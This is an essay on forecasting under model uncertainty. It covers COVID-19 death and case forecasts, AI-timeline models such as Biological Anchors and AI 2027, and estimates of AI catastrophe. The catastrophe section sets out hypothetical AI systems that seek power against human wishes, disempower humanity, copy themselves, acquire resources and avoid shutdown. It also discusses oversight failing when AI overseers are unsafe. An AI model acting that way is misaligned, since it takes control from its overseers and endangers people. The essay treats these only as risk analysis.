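AI forecasters would find it much harder to screen out outlying forecasts the way climate scientists screened out the hot models. Climate scientists could rely on the conservation of energy, which links the planet's temperature to the heat it gains and loses, and on the fact that the same physics applied during the last ice age. They also had more than a century of thermometer readings and a far longer record in ice and sediment. AI forecasters have no comparable law to limit how quickly capabilities can grow, and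 their data cover only a few years of rapidly changing systems. They therefore have a weaker case for discarding an outlying forecast than climate scientists had for discarding the hot models, and even the case against the hot models is now in dispute.

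## What epidemic forecasts teach about fast failure

Epidemic forecasters usually learn within weeks whether their predictions were wrong, whereas climate scientists may wait decades. During the COVID-19 pandemic, dozens of teams published forecasts that anyone could soon compare with reported deaths, and some of the most influential forecasts failed almost immediately.

### A curve that had to come down

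In March 2020 the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) at the University of Washington released a model of deaths and hospital demand in every US state. Most other models simulated transmission by moving people between groups such as susceptible, infected and recovered. According to *The disutility of compartmental model forecasts during the COVID-19 pandemic*, IHME objected that these models assumed random mixing and left out the effects of social distancing. IHME instead fitted a curve directly to reported deaths, which it considered more reliable than case counts when tests were scarce.

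The curve for each place was a bell:

daily deaths on day t = peak × exp[−α²(t − β)²]

Here β is the day of the peak, and α sets how fast deaths rise and fall. Suppose deaths rise from 100 to 1,000 a day in the three weeks before the peak. Because the bell is symmetrical, they must be back to 100 a day three weeks after the peak. By six weeks after the peak, the formula gives one death every ten days. If deaths instead kept falling tenfold every three weeks, there would still be 10 a day.

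New data could move the peak or change its height, but no values of α and β could produce a plateau or a second wave. The model was misspecified for any place where deaths declined slowly. Jewell, Lewnard and Jewell (2020), in *Caution Warranted*, pointed out that few epidemics had yet run their course, and that the most complete curve came from China's Hubei province. China had imposed stricter measures than other countries, after only 17 deaths. They also warned that IHME's uncertainty ranges did not account for the possibility that the model was wrong.

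IHME first forecast 81,000 US deaths over four months, with fewer than 10 a day by early June. In April it lowered the forecast to about 60,000. According to *The Use and Misuse of Mathematical Modeling for Infectious Disease Policymaking*, the country passed that number before the end of the month and had more than 125,000 confirmed deaths by July 1. Deaths therefore averaged about 1,000 a day through May and June, when IHME's bell curve had them falling almost to zero.

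The model also did badly one day ahead. *Learning as We Go* (Marchant, Samia and colleagues, 2020) checked the model's 95% intervals for the next day's deaths in each state. Over four days, between 51% and 76% of states fell outside them, when only 5% should have. The intervals seem to have described uncertainty about the curve but left out the noise in daily reports. The curve's bell shape is probably not the main reason for the misses, because a smooth curve can hardly go far wrong overnight. The most common error changed from predicting too many deaths on March 30 to predicting too few on March 31.

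The prediction intervals in IHME's April updates contained the next day's deaths in 74% to 100% of states, but mainly because they were much wider. The central predictions were no more accurate. After about five weeks, IHME replaced the curve with a hybrid that included a transmission model. Its intervals were narrower, and on its first day they contained the actual figure in only 45% of states.

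### Varying the inputs of a fixed structure

Models that simulated transmission were still subject to structural error. The UK government relied partly on CovidSim, a detailed simulation, to plan its response in March and April 2020. Wouter Edeling and colleagues later ran the code with many different inputs to see how uncertain its predictions were. They found that 19 of its 940 parameters had the most influence, and that the model could magnify uncertainty about them by up to 300%.

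*Researchers find substantial uncertainties in COVID-19 pandemic simulations* (Medical Xpress, 2021) reports that just three parameters caused half the variation in the simulations' results: the disease's latency period, the delay before infected people isolate, and the effectiveness of social distancing. The last two depend on behaviour, and governments can influence them.

Even with all this variation, the simulations differed systematically from the observed data. Varying the parameters could not correct the equations, just as it could not in Britain's climate projections for 2080, but epidemiologists could see the problem in their data within months.

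### Combining forecasts from 90 teams

In April 2020 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst launched the COVID-19 Forecast Hub, a shared archive. Teams submitted forecasts in a common format, and the Hub published evaluations of their accuracy. By May 2022 it had received 92 million predictions from more than 90 teams, according to *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset*.

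For deaths, each team gave 23 quantiles, the values that the outcome should fall below with probabilities from 1% to 99%. The Hub combined them into an ensemble by averaging the teams' values at each quantile. In July 2020 it switched to the median, which limits the influence of one extreme forecast. If five teams put the upper end of their range at 900, 1,000, 1,100, 1,200 and 20,000 deaths, the average is 4,840 but the median is 1,100.

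The Hub needed a score that teams could not improve just by widening their intervals, as IHME had done in April. For a 95% interval, it used

score = width of the interval + 40 × distance by which the outcome missed it

Lower scores are better. If the interval is 100 to 200 deaths and 210 people die, the score is 100 + 40 × 10, or 500. An interval of 90 to 210 would have scored 120. The full measure, called the weighted interval score, combines such scores for intervals of several widths with the error of the median.

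*Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) used it to compare 28 models over 79 weeks. The baseline model predicted that deaths would stay at last week's level, with a range based on past changes.

| Model | Error relative to baseline | Outcomes inside 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|
| Hub ensemble | 0.61 | 90% |
| UMass-MechBayes | 0.63 | 93% |
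| Karlen-pypm | 0.64 | 86% |
| IHME's later model | 0.79 | 59% |
| Baseline | 1.00 | 88% |
| UCLA-SuEIR | 1.37 | 31% |

Nine models did no better than the baseline. The ensemble made the single best forecast less often than any other model, but it was in the top half more than 75% of the time, and it was the only one to beat the baseline in every location. It was only slightly better than the best single model, but it had the practical advantage that nobody had to know in advance which model would be best.

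The Hub's researchers found that choosing weights from past performance, as stacking does, improved accuracy only modestly and made performance more erratic. Models that did well for several weeks often did badly afterwards, so their records were a poor basis for weighting them.

Forecasts of deaths four weeks ahead had about 76% more error than those one week ahead. Two teams also forecast 20 weeks ahead, and their error was three to four times the one-week error. The ensemble of models was least accurate when trends changed. Models generally predicted too few deaths while a wave was rising and too many while it was falling, and combining them could not remove an error that most of them shared.

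### Withdrawing the case forecasts

Deaths are easier to forecast than cases because reported cases give several weeks' warning of deaths, while nothing in ordinary health data gives a similar warning of cases. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (Lopez, Cramer et al., 2024) evaluated 9.7 million case forecasts and found that only seven teams' models beat the baseline at state level. The ensemble's 95% intervals for the following week contained the actual figure in fewer than half the states and territories as the winter wave of 2020 began, and again as the Delta and Omicron waves grew.

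In September 2021, Reich, Tibshirani and colleagues (2021), who included the Hub's leaders, explained why they were dropping case forecasts more than one week ahead and hospitalization forecasts more than two weeks ahead from the official ensemble. Their informal rule was that a published forecast's 95% intervals should never contain fewer than half the outcomes for more than three consecutive weeks. They also compared each forecast with the baseline, since very wide intervals could pass the first test. Death forecasts passed at every horizon up to four weeks.

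Requiring several bad weeks was sensible because one surprise, such as a new variant, can make forecasts fail in many states at once. But the leaders chose the rule after seeing the record, and it allows almost a month of very poor forecasts before anyone acts. They kept producing the withdrawn forecasts for research and said they would want to see good results through the rise and fall of another wave before publishing them again.

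The remaining one-week case forecasts soon failed too. The CDC stopped publishing them in December 2021, as Omicron spread. In the last set, reported cases fell outside the 95% intervals in most places at every horizon.

A model's good record in quiet months was poor evidence that it would forecast the next wave well. Even LNQ-ens1, the best model for forecasting cases, is hard to judge because its team stopped submitting forecasts in June 2021, before the Delta wave, though its coverage until then was nearly right. But judging models only at turning points would reward anyone who constantly predicts dramatic change. Evaluators need the full record, with scores for rising and falling periods shown separately.

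### When people react to a forecast

Epidemic forecasts are also hard to score because people may act on them. Suppose 1,000 people will die next month if nobody changes their behaviour, but every 100 deaths in the published forecast make people cautious enough to prevent 50. A forecast of 1,000 then leads to 500 deaths, a forecast of 500 leads to 750, and only a forecast of about 667 comes true.

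To find that number, the forecaster must know how strongly people will react. Park, Kim and Lee (2021), in *Inherently high uncertainty in predicting the time evolution of epidemics*, modified a standard transmission model so that people became more careful as infections rose. In their model, a relatively small change in behaviour delayed the peak by up to 50%.

The most accurate forecast may not be the most useful either. In the example, publishing 1,000 saves more lives than publishing 667, but a scorer would record it as wrong by a factor of two. A rule for withdrawing bad forecasts could therefore remove a warning because people had listened to it.

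This excuse explains few of the failures in the Hub's record, because successful warnings make forecasts look too high, while the COVID-19 death models generally lost more points for forecasts that were too low. A reassuring forecast could turn out too low, though, if it made people careless. Still, forecasters can avoid much of the problem by publishing two numbers that can both be right whatever people do, such as 1,000 deaths if people keep their present habits and 500 if they halve their contacts.

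### Projections with stated assumptions

The US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub, formed in December 2020, did this on a large scale. In nearly every round, its organizers chose two important uncertainties and set a high and a low value for each, which gave four scenarios. For example, a new variant might spread quickly or slowly, and vaccination might reach many people or few. Between four and nine teams then projected cases, hospitalizations and deaths under each scenario for the next 3 to 12 months.

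Teams that disagree over such long periods may have different theories of the epidemic, so the method of combining their forecasts matters. Suppose one team's 95% interval is 90 to 110 deaths and another's is 290 to 310. Averaging the endpoints gives 190 to 210, a range neither team considers likely. From its fourth round, the Hub instead averaged the probabilities after trimming the extremes. In this example, averaging the probabilities without trimming would give an interval of about 92 to 308, which preserves the disagreement.

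A projection can be wrong because its assumptions did not come true or because the models were bad. *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response* (Howerton, Contamin and colleagues, 2023) separated these two causes. The real values fell between the high and low assumptions for 14 of the 19 uncertainties that the study could assess. But in half of the 14 published rounds, a variant that no scenario had included became dominant, on average 22 weeks into the projection.

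They then scored the models only where the assumptions had been reasonable. They dropped every week after an unexpected variant grew to half of infections, and from the remaining weeks kept only the scenarios closest to what happened. This left 31% of the original material.

| Rounds | Assumptions | Projections | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 and 7 (Delta) | Included the variant's real transmissibility | Missed the size and timing of the wave | Models |
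| 10 | Omicron made them obsolete | Withheld before release | Assumptions |
| 11 and 12 (Omicron) | Included the real values | Followed the wave well | Little from either |

Even in the selected weeks, the combined projection's 95% intervals contained only about 79% of outcomes, though the typical single model's contained only around 40%. The combined projection had 39% to 58% less error than a forecast of no change, but it identified only 24% of the periods when the epidemic was growing.

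The separation is imperfect because Howerton and colleagues had no good data on how closely people followed distancing rules, so some errors they attributed to the models may have come from the assumptions. If the models had been sound and the selection right, the projections for the selected weeks should have been the most accurate. That was true in only 57% of comparisons, so some projections were accurate for the wrong reasons.

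### Rules for an AI forecast

Epidemiologists have since built shared software for this work. *Coordinating collaborative infectious disease modeling projects with the hubverse* describes tools that let a new group collect, combine and score forecasts without writing its own system. AI forecasters could take the same approach for anything they can count often, such as a deployed agent's failures.

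Suppose several teams forecast how many tasks the company's agent will fail each week, and the company publishes their median forecast and its scores. It should decide in advance when to withdraw the forecast. If the 95% intervals miss with probability m each week, and weeks are independent, the average wait for two misses in a row is

(1 + m) / m² weeks

For sound intervals, m is 0.05 and the wait is 420 weeks, or about eight years, so withdrawing a forecast after two consecutive misses would rarely remove a good one. If the intervals miss half the time, as the case forecasts did at their worst, the wait is six weeks. Failures with a common cause, such as the library fault, could trigger the rule sooner, which would give the engineers a reason to look for that cause.

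Each forecast should also state the policy it assumes. If the agent fails one task in 1,000 and the company expects 10,000 tasks a week under limited deployment, the company should forecast about 10 failures a week. If customers submit 30,000 tasks that week and 30 fail, the company estimated the failure rate correctly but underestimated use. If the company adds safeguards because of the forecast, evaluators can judge the forecast by the weeks before the change and ask for a new one afterwards.

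Unlike an epidemic, an unprecedented AI catastrophe has no weekly case counts to check forecasts against, so forecasters can score only their predictions of its precursors. Good scores on those predictions may come entirely from a stable period. Before trusting their models through a sudden change in AI capabilities, forecasters would need to see how the models performed during earlier sudden changes.

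## Forecasting when transformative AI will arrive

AI suddenly began to improve faster in 2024, after several well-known forecasts of transformative AI (AI that changes society on the scale of the industrial revolution) had been published. The forecasts included enough detail for others to work out which assumptions failed.

### Biological Anchors

In her 2020 forecast, Biological Anchors, Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computation developers would need to train a transformative system and how fast their effective compute was growing, then worked out when they would have enough. Nobody knew the requirement, so she took a weighted average of several guesses based on biology. Her forecast centred on the 2050s. Unlike the weights in Bayesian model averaging, hers came from judgement, because no data could show which guess was right.

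In February 2026, the blogger Scott Alexander revisited the forecast in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten) because its date now seemed about 20 years too late. He traced most of the error to algorithmic progress, the rate at which better methods reduce the computation needed for a given result. Cotra had assumed efficiency would improve by 30% a year, but later data from Epoch AI indicated 200%. Effective compute therefore grew 10.7-fold a year instead of 3.6-fold.

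A rough calculation shows how much that number matters. Suppose a transformative system needs a trillion times the effective compute of GPT-3, the leading model of 2020.

| Assumptions | Yearly growth | Years needed |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's | 3.6-fold | 22 |
| Cotra's, with algorithmic progress corrected | 8.3-fold | 13 |
| Epoch AI's figures throughout | 10.7-fold | 12 |

Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model. Her main source found that the computation needed to match a 2012 image classifier halved about every 16 months, an improvement of 68% a year. She then lowered the rate, partly because researchers could not optimise directly for a transformative task nobody had yet achieved. Later research found much faster progress on hard tasks than on easy ones like matching the 2012 classifier. On a logarithmic scale, her adjustment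 accounts for about three tenths of the gap between 30% and 200%, and the choice of benchmark accounts for the rest.

### A wrong number or a wrong model

Alexander treats this mainly as an error in a parameter. When another analyst put Epoch AI's figures into a related model from 2023, its date for human-level AI moved from 2043 to 2030. But Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research also identified a structural flaw in the original model, which used single values for important rates instead of distributions. Readers could enter other values, but the published probabilities gave no weight to progress of 200% a year. That helps explain why the model put less than 10% on dates as early as today's typical forecast. If Cotra had used a distribution over the rate, the central date could still have been late, but the early 2030s would have had much more weight.

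One reply to Alexander's review argued that the whole method was unsound because averaging guesses helps only if the process that produces them is reliable. One of Cotra's anchors counted all the computation in animal brains over evolution, most of it in nematode worms. The same critic said that AI had sped up through a new paradigm, in which models reason for longer before answering, and that Eliezer Yudkowsky had been right to expect such shifts. A commenter answered that long reasoning soon costs more than hiring people, so it cannot replace growth in training.

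Alexander defends the anchors by arguing that the extreme ones cancel out and that keeping only the most plausible one barely changes the estimate. This supports the central date, but an implausible anchor can still distort the probabilities of very early and very late dates, which matter most for risk planning. It is also too soon to say that the forecast missed by 20 years, because transformative AI has not arrived. Analysts have measured the error in the growth rate, but they can compare the date only with newer forecasts.

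### A forecast from the lack of success so far

In 2021 Tom Davidson made very few assumptions when he tried to forecast the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. His semi-informative priors use little more than the year AI research began, which he took to be 1956, and the fact that it has not yet produced AGI.

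Laplace's rule would treat each year as a trial and give a chance of 1/(n + 2) after n failures. That implies a 50% chance of success in the very first year, which is absurd for such an ambitious goal. Davidson used a more general version:

chance of success next year = 1 / (n + 1/f)

Here f is the chance of success in the first year, and setting it to 1/2 gives Laplace's rule. Davidson compared AGI with other ambitious research goals and settled on about 1 in 300. After 64 failures by 2020, the chance for the next year was 1 in 364. The chance of success within the 16 years to 2036 was

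1 − (363/364) × (364/365) × … × (378/379) = 1 − 363/379, or 4.2%

The answer depends on what counts as a trial. If research effort grew so fast that those 16 years contained as many trials as the previous 64, the chance would be 15%. Davidson tried several definitions, based on calendar time, researchers' work and computing power, and his central estimate was about 8%.

Davidson's method is a useful starting point for someone who distrusts every detailed model, but it updates only on failures to build AGI. If nobody has built AGI by 2026, the calendar-year version lowers the probability of AGI by 2036 from 4.2% to 2.6%, even though AI has improved enormously. Davidson intended the method as a prior to combine with other evidence, which now matters far more than the prior.

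### The curve behind AI 2027

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over coding and then AI research during 2027. One of its supporting models extrapolated METR's time horizon, the length of tasks AI can complete, until it reached the level of a superhuman coder. A computational physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique of that model later that year.

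The main target was a curve with about 40% of the weight, in which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the last. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, infinitely many doublings take

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months

The time horizon therefore becomes infinite before the end of 2029, however short it was at the start. When a reader changed the starting value from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the simulation's median date for a superhuman coder was still 2035. The original model also fixed the 10% with no allowance for error.

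Titotal then ran the model backwards and found that its formula for the effect of AI on research implied that progress in 2025 was about 66% faster than in 2022. One of the forecasters had estimated that AI tools were adding only 3% to 30%. Titotal also fitted two curves, each with three parameters, to METR's 11 data points. The curves matched the data about equally well, but by 2030 one gave an infinite time horizon and the other a horizon of a few months.

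The forecasters conceded several mistakes, paid titotal a $500 bounty and corrected the model. They defended their use of judgement by arguing that some important factors have no data yet and that leaving them out would make the forecast worse. They also said that without the accelerating curve, the rest of their model still gave a more than 10% chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, moved his median date for AGI from 2031 to 2033 that July, partly because of the corrections.

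The critique shows that the early dates came largely from the assumed shape of the curve. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario, and later raised the figure to 75%. That is a good record for such a detailed forecast, but it doesn't show that the curve was right, since many other curves would have fitted the same period.

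### Three anchors with similar dates

The group's newer model forecasts the arrival of an Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. The time horizon is a poor guide to this milestone because nobody knows what horizon it requires. For *AI 2027*'s similar milestone, one forecaster had chosen a horizon of 1.5 months and another 10 years.

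In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) therefore added two more anchors. One is coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. The other is the leading AI company's revenue, which had grown tenfold for every 15-point rise on Epoch AI's capabilities index. Each author weighted the three anchors by judgement, and the model combined the results.

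The group also published a simple version of the uplift method, in which uplift minus 1 grows exponentially:

months remaining = doubling time × log₂[(required uplift − 1) / (present uplift − 1)]

Daniel Kokotajlo estimated a present uplift of 2, a required uplift of 20 and a doubling time of 5 months. The table varies only the present uplift.

| Present uplift | Where the figure comes from | Months remaining | Date |
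|---|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | Kokotajlo's rough lower bound, from a METR study | 44 | Spring 2030 |
| 2 | Kokotajlo's central estimate | 21 | Spring 2028 |
| 4 | A survey of Anthropic's staff | 13 | Autumn 2027 |

Uncertainty about how much AI helps programmers today is enough to shift the forecast date by two and a half years. Better measurement could reduce that uncertainty fairly quickly.

All three anchors gave similar dates for the Automated Coder, and Kokotajlo took this as some reason for more confidence. The agreement is weak evidence, because the anchors rely on much of the same modeling. Each anchor sets the capability that an Automated Coder needs, but the same model then calculates how fast AI reaches it. The same few people also chose the parameters for all three. The AI Futures Project says that they tried not to look at the results while choosing, but acknowledges that they may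 have been subconsciously biased. Lifland did look at the simple uplift model's results before setting his uplift parameters. As with the climate evidence, averaging estimates that share errors reduces uncertainty much less than averaging independent ones.

### Adjusting the model by hand

The authors adjusted the model's output when making their own forecasts. Brendan Halstead's results from the model put the chance of an Automated Coder at 70% by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He thought these figures were too confident and reduced them to 60% and 80%. Lifland had made a similar adjustment in 2025, when his median for a superhuman coder was 2030 and the model's was December 2028. In August 2026 he thought 2030 looked like the better estimate, and he again moved his forecast later to allow for unknown mistakes, but by less than in 2025.

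Halstead's figures match a weight of 80% on the model and 20% on an unknown alternative that gives a 20% chance by 2030 and 40% by 2035. They also match a weight of 75% on the model and 25% on an alternative that gives 30% by 2030 and 50% by 2035. Publishing such a breakdown would let readers see how much of the adjustment comes from distrust of the model and how much from a belief that progress will be slower.

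An unknown mistake could make the forecast too late as well as too early, so an allowance for model error should spread the distribution in both directions unless there is a specific reason to expect delay. Lifland had such a reason, since a shortage of training data might slow progress. Cotra's adjustment to algorithmic progress had also pushed her dates later, and it made her forecast worse.

### The surprise in November

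Evidence against the August model arrived within three months. METR examined Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company's AI was improving about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI itself was responsible for about 80% of the current speed-up. From this, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculated that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. In August, even the most aggressive author's version of the model gave less than a 4% chance of so large an effect by November.

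This was a failed predictive check, even though the three anchors had agreed. The authors looked for the fault but reached no firm conclusion. They now all expect a superhuman AI researcher, a system that could replace a company's entire human research staff, to arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. In August, Kokotajlo, then the most bullish of the group, had given this a 50% chance of happening before 2029.

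One of their new forecasts keeps only the simulated futures in which AI speeds up progress by 1.7 times in November 2026. Its median date for the AI researcher is February 2027. This amounts to applying Bayes' rule to a model that has just failed a check, and the remaining futures may match the new figure for the wrong reasons. When they also required a speed-up of 1.2 times in May, the median date moved later. Their simpler extrapolations mostly give dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028, and deserve at least as much weight as this forecast until someone finds the model's fault.

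The METR estimate is uncertain. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives METR's central estimate of the faster pace as 1.9 times the earlier pace, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other assumptions about the difficulty of the test questions gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. At 1.1, AI would be adding very little, and the result would not undermine the August model. Part of the increase could also be temporary, as with the break in OpenAI's pretraining loss.

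Forecasts have changed a lot in a short time. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. By November he expected a system more advanced than the Automated Coder in 2027. The next year's evidence could move such dates by another year or two, in either direction.

### Surveys and track records

Surveys of researchers give much later dates. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for RAND, reports that AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a median of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task. The median in a survey one year earlier was 2060. In the 2023 survey, the median for the full automation of labour was 2116. Automating all jobs also requires companies to adopt the technology, but 69 years is a very long time for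 that, which suggests that many respondents had no settled view.

On the forecasting site Metaculus, the median date for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. Sarma and colleagues treat the shift towards earlier dates across surveys, forecasting sites and models as a robust signal, but any specific date as unreliable. They also warn that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can lead them to make the same errors. Nobody can yet check the forecasters' calibration on AGI, because no forecast of its arrival has come due.

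*Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares many forecasts of narrower AI achievements with what happened.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| METR time horizon at 80% success | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
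| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a problem such as a Millennium Prize problem | Median AI researcher: about 2054 | Apparently solved one in September 2026 |

Superforecasters, people with excellent records of forecasting world politics, underestimated AI more than AI experts did. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic output, so the errors were mainly about what AI could do.

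Most of these misses stem from the same faster trend, so they are not independent failures. Todd explains that in early 2025 nobody knew whether the speed-up of 2024 would last, and that his own forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one, which was a reasonable compromise at the time. The record gives good reason to distrust confident forecasts of slow progress, but it covers only one period of acceleration and can't show how forecasters would perform in a slowdown.

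### A checklist for timeline forecasts

1. Find the exact milestone and the conditions. The AI Futures Project forecasts what will happen if development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so a pause would not prove it wrong.
2. Identify the input that moves the date most, and check that the forecast gives it a range. For Biological Anchors, that input was algorithmic progress.
3. Run the model backwards and compare the result with what people observed.
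4. Try other curves that fit the same data. If they give very different dates, the date comes from the choice of curve.
5. When several methods agree, list the data, equations and people they share.
6. Look for the model's output before and after any adjustment by hand. An adjustment for unknown errors should make both early and late dates more likely.
7. Ask which results in the next few months would count against the forecast, and see how its authors responded the last time they were surprised.

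## Estimating the probability of an AI catastrophe

The probability that transformative AI ends in catastrophe is a separate question from when it will arrive. Because there are no past AI catastrophes to count, most people who estimate this probability split the question into smaller ones, assign each a probability by judgement, and multiply the probabilities.

### Multiplying the steps

Carlsmith (2021) made one of the best-known estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* He considered AI systems that can make plans, understand how to gain power over people, and outperform the best humans at tasks such as research or persuasion. Each probability in his argument is conditional on all the earlier steps being true.

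| Step, by 2070 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Developers can build such systems at a feasible cost | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% |
| Systems that won't seek power against human wishes are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
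| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is about 5%. Low and high guesses for each step gave results from about 1% to 40%, and in 2022 Carlsmith raised his own estimate to more than 10%. He treats the product as a lower bound, because a catastrophe could happen even if some of the steps don't. For example, someone without a strong incentive to build a dangerous system might build one out of curiosity.

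People are often reluctant to give any step a probability near 1, so adding steps tends to lower the total. Someone who never gives a step more than 80% can get at most 26% from six steps and 11% from ten. The AI risk theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. Carlsmith checked for it by restating his argument in three steps, and again got about 5%. This is only weak evidence that he avoided the fallacy, since he deliberately kept his numbers consistent. But he points out that people who estimate the total directly can overlook how many things have to go wrong.

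The direction of the bias depends on which outcome the estimator divides into steps. If survival required six successes, and the same reluctance to go higher kept the probability assigned to each at or below 80%, the estimated chance of catastrophe would be at least 74%.

### Multiplying the safeguards

*AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2026) describes four ways humanity might survive the next few thousand years: extremely powerful AI is scientifically too hard to build, governments ban it, its goals leave people unharmed, or people can reliably detect and disable dangerous systems. AI destroys humanity only if all four fail.

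If each of the four safeguards has a 50% chance of working once the earlier ones have failed, the chance of destruction is 0.5⁴, or about 6%. An optimist who gives each safeguard a 90% chance gets 1 in 10,000, and a pessimist who gives each a 10% chance gets 66%.

The formula allows for safeguards that fail together, but only if the estimator chooses the conditional probabilities correctly. Suppose all four depend on how fast AI advances. Rapid progress would make a technical barrier unlikely and leave less time to agree on a ban, shape the systems' goals or learn to oversee them. If progress is fast, each safeguard fails with probability 0.9. If it is slow, each fails with probability 0.1. The two cases are equally likely, so each safeguard still fails half the time overall, but the chance that all four fail is

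(0.9⁴ + 0.1⁴) / 2 = 0.33

This is more than five times the figure for independent safeguards. Each failure is evidence that progress is fast, so the chance of failure rises from 0.5 for the first safeguard to 0.82 for the second, 0.89 for the third and 0.90 for the fourth. Someone who answers 50% every time ignores this evidence, much as the engineers ignored the library fault.

The same arithmetic applies to a reader who cannot decide between the optimist and the pessimist. Averaging their final answers gives 33%, but averaging their answers for each safeguard and then multiplying gives 6%, which is far too low.

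A shared cause of failure can also lower the risk. If the failure of any one of the four safeguards were enough for catastrophe, the probability of catastrophe would be 94% if they failed independently but 67% with the shared cause.

### Missing links and missing stories

*What are the odds?* (Grossi, 2025), a response to an earlier version of the survival stories, links the success of oversight to the success of alignment (giving AI systems safe goals). People will probably use AI to oversee powerful AI, which works only if the overseer's own goals are safe. If half of the ways oversight could succeed depend on this, a failure of alignment cuts oversight's chance of success from 50% to 25%. This raises the overall chance of destruction from 6.25% to 9.4%. Grossi gets 10.4% by also linking some kinds of oversight to a ban.

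These figures are better evidence for the direction of the error than for its size, because Grossi assumes that each kind of oversight is equally likely. If there were one kind of oversight that depends on safe AI and two that don't, the answer would be 8.3%.

Grossi also argues that a failed attempt at a ban could weaken later safeguards, because researchers would have had less chance to learn how to control powerful systems. A single probability that "the ban fails" combines this case with the case where nobody attempted one.

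Adding a catch-all for unknown ways to survive makes the answer even less stable. If the catch-all has a 50% chance of working, the chance of destruction falls to 3.1%. If it contains four separate ways to survive, each with a 50% chance of working, the chance of destruction falls to 0.4%. Grossi concludes that nobody can sensibly choose a probability for the catch-all.

The philosopher Leonard Dung suggests using both methods together. The safeguard estimate is too high if it leaves out a way to survive, and the step-by-step estimate is too low if it leaves out a path to catastrophe, so they can serve as upper and lower bounds, respectively. For example, he thinks the list of safeguards neglects the possibility that humanity survives because there are so many powerful AI systems that none can defeat the rest.

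Cappelen and colleagues accept this in principle but doubt that they have missed much. They compare their list to the obvious reasons a friend might skip a party, which are usually enough to predict whether the friend will come. The comparison makes their method look more reliable than it is, because people have seen many friends skip parties but have no experience of surviving extremely powerful AI.

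The bounds are also only as accurate as the guesses behind them. Someone who accepted both Carlsmith's later figure of more than 10% and a 50% chance for each safeguard would have a lower bound above the upper bound. Dung considers such conflicts useful because they reveal an error in at least one estimate. Part of this conflict could come from different definitions. Cappelen and colleagues do not count a future in which AI systems govern but leave people free in their personal lives as a catastrophe, whereas Carlsmith probably would.

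### A disagreement that survived discussion

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which superforecasters and subject experts spent several months forecasting threats to humanity. They worked in teams and had incentives to share persuasive arguments. The median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave about 3%. Neither group persuaded the other much, though they often agreed about AI's near future.

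The institute then tried a smaller, more intensive format, which Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. In April and May 2023, it brought together 11 people concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. Over eight weeks, the typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical concerned participant spent 31. Participants read background material, debated online and by video, and looked for questions whose answers would change their minds.

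| | Concerned group | Sceptical group |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 25% | 0.10% |
| The same, at the end | 20% | 0.12% |
| AI surpasses people at most economically relevant cognitive work by 2100 | 88% | 90% |
| AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2045 | 2450 |
| Severe harm from AI within 1,000 years, including large population loss or very low well-being | 40% | 30% |

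Some of these small changes had causes outside the debate. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates attributed this to the attention AI risk received after the release of GPT-4. Misunderstanding probably does not explain the remaining gap, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well.

One of the best short-term questions they found was whether evaluators would discover, before 2030, an AI system that could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents by only about 5% on average. This fits the earlier argument that the probability of an unprecedented catastrophe is not canonical, since the groups began with different views of the world. The sceptics expected large changes to be slow and distrusted long theoretical arguments. The concerned group started from the observation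 that many species died out after humans arrived.

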